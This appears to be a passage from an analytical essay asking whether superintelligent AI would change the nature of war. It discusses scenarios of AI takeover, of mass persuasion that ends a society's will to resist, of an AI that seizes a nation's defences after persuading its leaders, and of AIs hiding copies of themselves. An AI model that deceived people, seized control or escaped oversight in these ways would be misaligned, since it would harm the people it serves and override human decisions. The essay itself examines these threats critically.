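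Surrendering first is also dangerous if nothing can make the stronger side keep its word. In 149 BC Carthage tried to avoid a war with Rome by handing over 300 hostages and then its weapons. The Roman consuls then ordered the Carthaginians to abandon their city and move inland. They refused and held out for three years before Rome destroyed the city. An AI might be kinder than Rome, but people who can't tell an honest AI from a deceptive one can't estimate the probability that Totschnig's advice depends on.

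Totschnig is right that trying to control a superintelligent AI might provoke it. But giving up control would not settle the rivalry over resources that Bostrom described.

### Defeat without a fight

Goldstein's theory does not cover AIs that are dramatically stronger than people. He says it also does not apply to humans who step on anthills, because ants can't inflict significant losses on them.

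People facing a superintelligence might be in the same position as the emus that Australian soldiers tried to kill in 1932, but with less chance of getting away. The government sent the soldiers, with two machine guns, in November because emus were ruining wheat crops in Western Australia. The birds scattered, and the soldiers withdrew in December after killing far fewer than the farmers had hoped. Australians jokingly call this the Emu War, but the emus had no demands and could not have surrendered.

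Clausewitz thought that war begins with the defender, because a conqueror wants possession and would be happy to march in unopposed. There is a war only if somebody resists. When Germany invaded Denmark in April 1940, the Danish government saw no hope and stopped the fighting within hours. If a superintelligence killed everyone in one night with an engineered disease, there would be no time for even that much resistance, so the attack would be a massacre rather than a war and would not change the nature of war.

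In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article for Marine Corps University Press, Ben Zweibelson (2026) describes a defeat that people might not notice. In what he calls a phantasmal war, the AI attacks a society's shared sense of what is real, using fake videos, financial panics and cyberattacks that nobody can trace, and soldiers never leave their barracks. In one of his scenarios, 80 per cent of Taiwan's people stop wanting to resist China almost overnight, and most of the rest have little access to computers or social media. He thinks Sun Tzu, the ancient Chinese strategist who held that all war is deception, is a better guide to such conflicts than Clausewitz.

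A conquest without violence, however complete, would not be war in Clausewitz's sense but something closer to fraud. If AI made such conquests possible, states might have less use for war, but the nature of war would not change. The scenario also requires a machine that can change millions of people's minds in a few days about a question they have argued over all their lives, and nobody has shown that any intelligence could do this.

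Zweibelson makes a broader case in an earlier article, *PART II: Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (2023). He says that humans invented war and that for more than 40 centuries only they have decided how to wage it. He expects them to lose this role in stages. People still make most decisions to use force, but some missile defences already fire by themselves while a person watches. Later, machines may act too fast for anyone to follow, and eventually a single superintelligence might make every important decision for civilisation. Because war is a human idea, Zweibelson thinks a superintelligence might replace it with something people could not understand.

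In the 2026 article, Zweibelson asks why an AI would limit itself to the ideas of Clausewitz, a nineteenth-century Prussian. But Clausewitz was describing what happens when two sides use force to impose their will on each other, whether or not they share his ideas. Zhang Yi, for example, broke up the alliance against Qin long before Clausewitz wrote. Zweibelson's argument about policy is stronger. If people no longer decided what a war was for, it would no longer serve their policy, though it might still serve the AI's.

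### When machines fight machines

Zweibelson's 2026 article opens with an imaginary war between AIs. In May 2030, an American AI takes control of the country's defences after telling its leaders that nothing else can stop a Chinese attack. Within 12 hours, China's AI decides that the threat is almost certain and strikes. The machines destroy each other without directly harming anybody, but nearly all advanced technology is lost with them. People are left living as they did in the seventeenth century, unsure which side has won.

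The Chinese machine attacks because a rival has suddenly become more dangerous, as in any preventive war. Zweibelson expects the first superintelligence to try to eliminate any competitor that is about to appear, for much the same reason. These machines have hostile intentions and a purpose, and each must still deal with an opponent it can't fully predict. But the policy of the two governments no longer directs the war. Both wanted security, and neither had any part in the decisions that ruined them.

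It is less clear whether such a conflict would be violent enough to count as war. Thomas Rid, a scholar of cyber conflict, argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2013) that no known cyberattack had met all of Clausewitz's criteria, partly because none had killed anyone. A conflict in which two AIs wrecked only each other's computers would not meet them for the same reason. In Zweibelson's story, however, billions of people lose modern farming and medicine overnight, and a great many of them would die.

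Compagnoni goes further and imagines AIs with their own societies, which might fight over things that mean nothing to people. He thinks such wars would differ in nature from human ones and may require a new theory alongside *On War*. This is a guess, and Compagnoni accepts that the past may be no guide to a superintelligence. It is therefore as hard to say how such machines would fight as whether they would fight at all. They might be able to inspect each other's code to see whether a promise was sincere, which would solve a problem that has caused many human wars. Or they might hide copies of themselves, as governments hide missiles.

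People caught in the fighting might not care about the distinction. During the Thirty Years' War, armies plundered the villages of German peasants who had no say in what Sweden or the emperor wanted, but the peasants still knew they were in a war.

### What a common enemy would change

A common enemy mostly changes who fights whom. In June 1941 Britain and the Soviet Union became partners within a day, but the war they fought together was the same kind of war as before. Even if fear of a superintelligence ended all fighting between people, it would change how often wars happen but not the nature of war.

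For Clausewitz's theory, the nature of the enemy matters more than whether humankind unites against it. If people could resist the machine and bargain with it, they would be fighting a political war, however many countries took part. If they could do neither, their destruction would not be a war, even if all humankind had allied against the machine.

A common enemy could still change wars between people indirectly. Even governments that now insist on human approval would have to let their machines respond without it to an AI that attacks within seconds. By the time the danger passed, they and their neighbours would have learned to rely on these systems. Former allies would then face each other with weapons that might escalate a border clash before any minister had heard of it. They could agree to put people back in charge, but each would have to trust the others to do the same.
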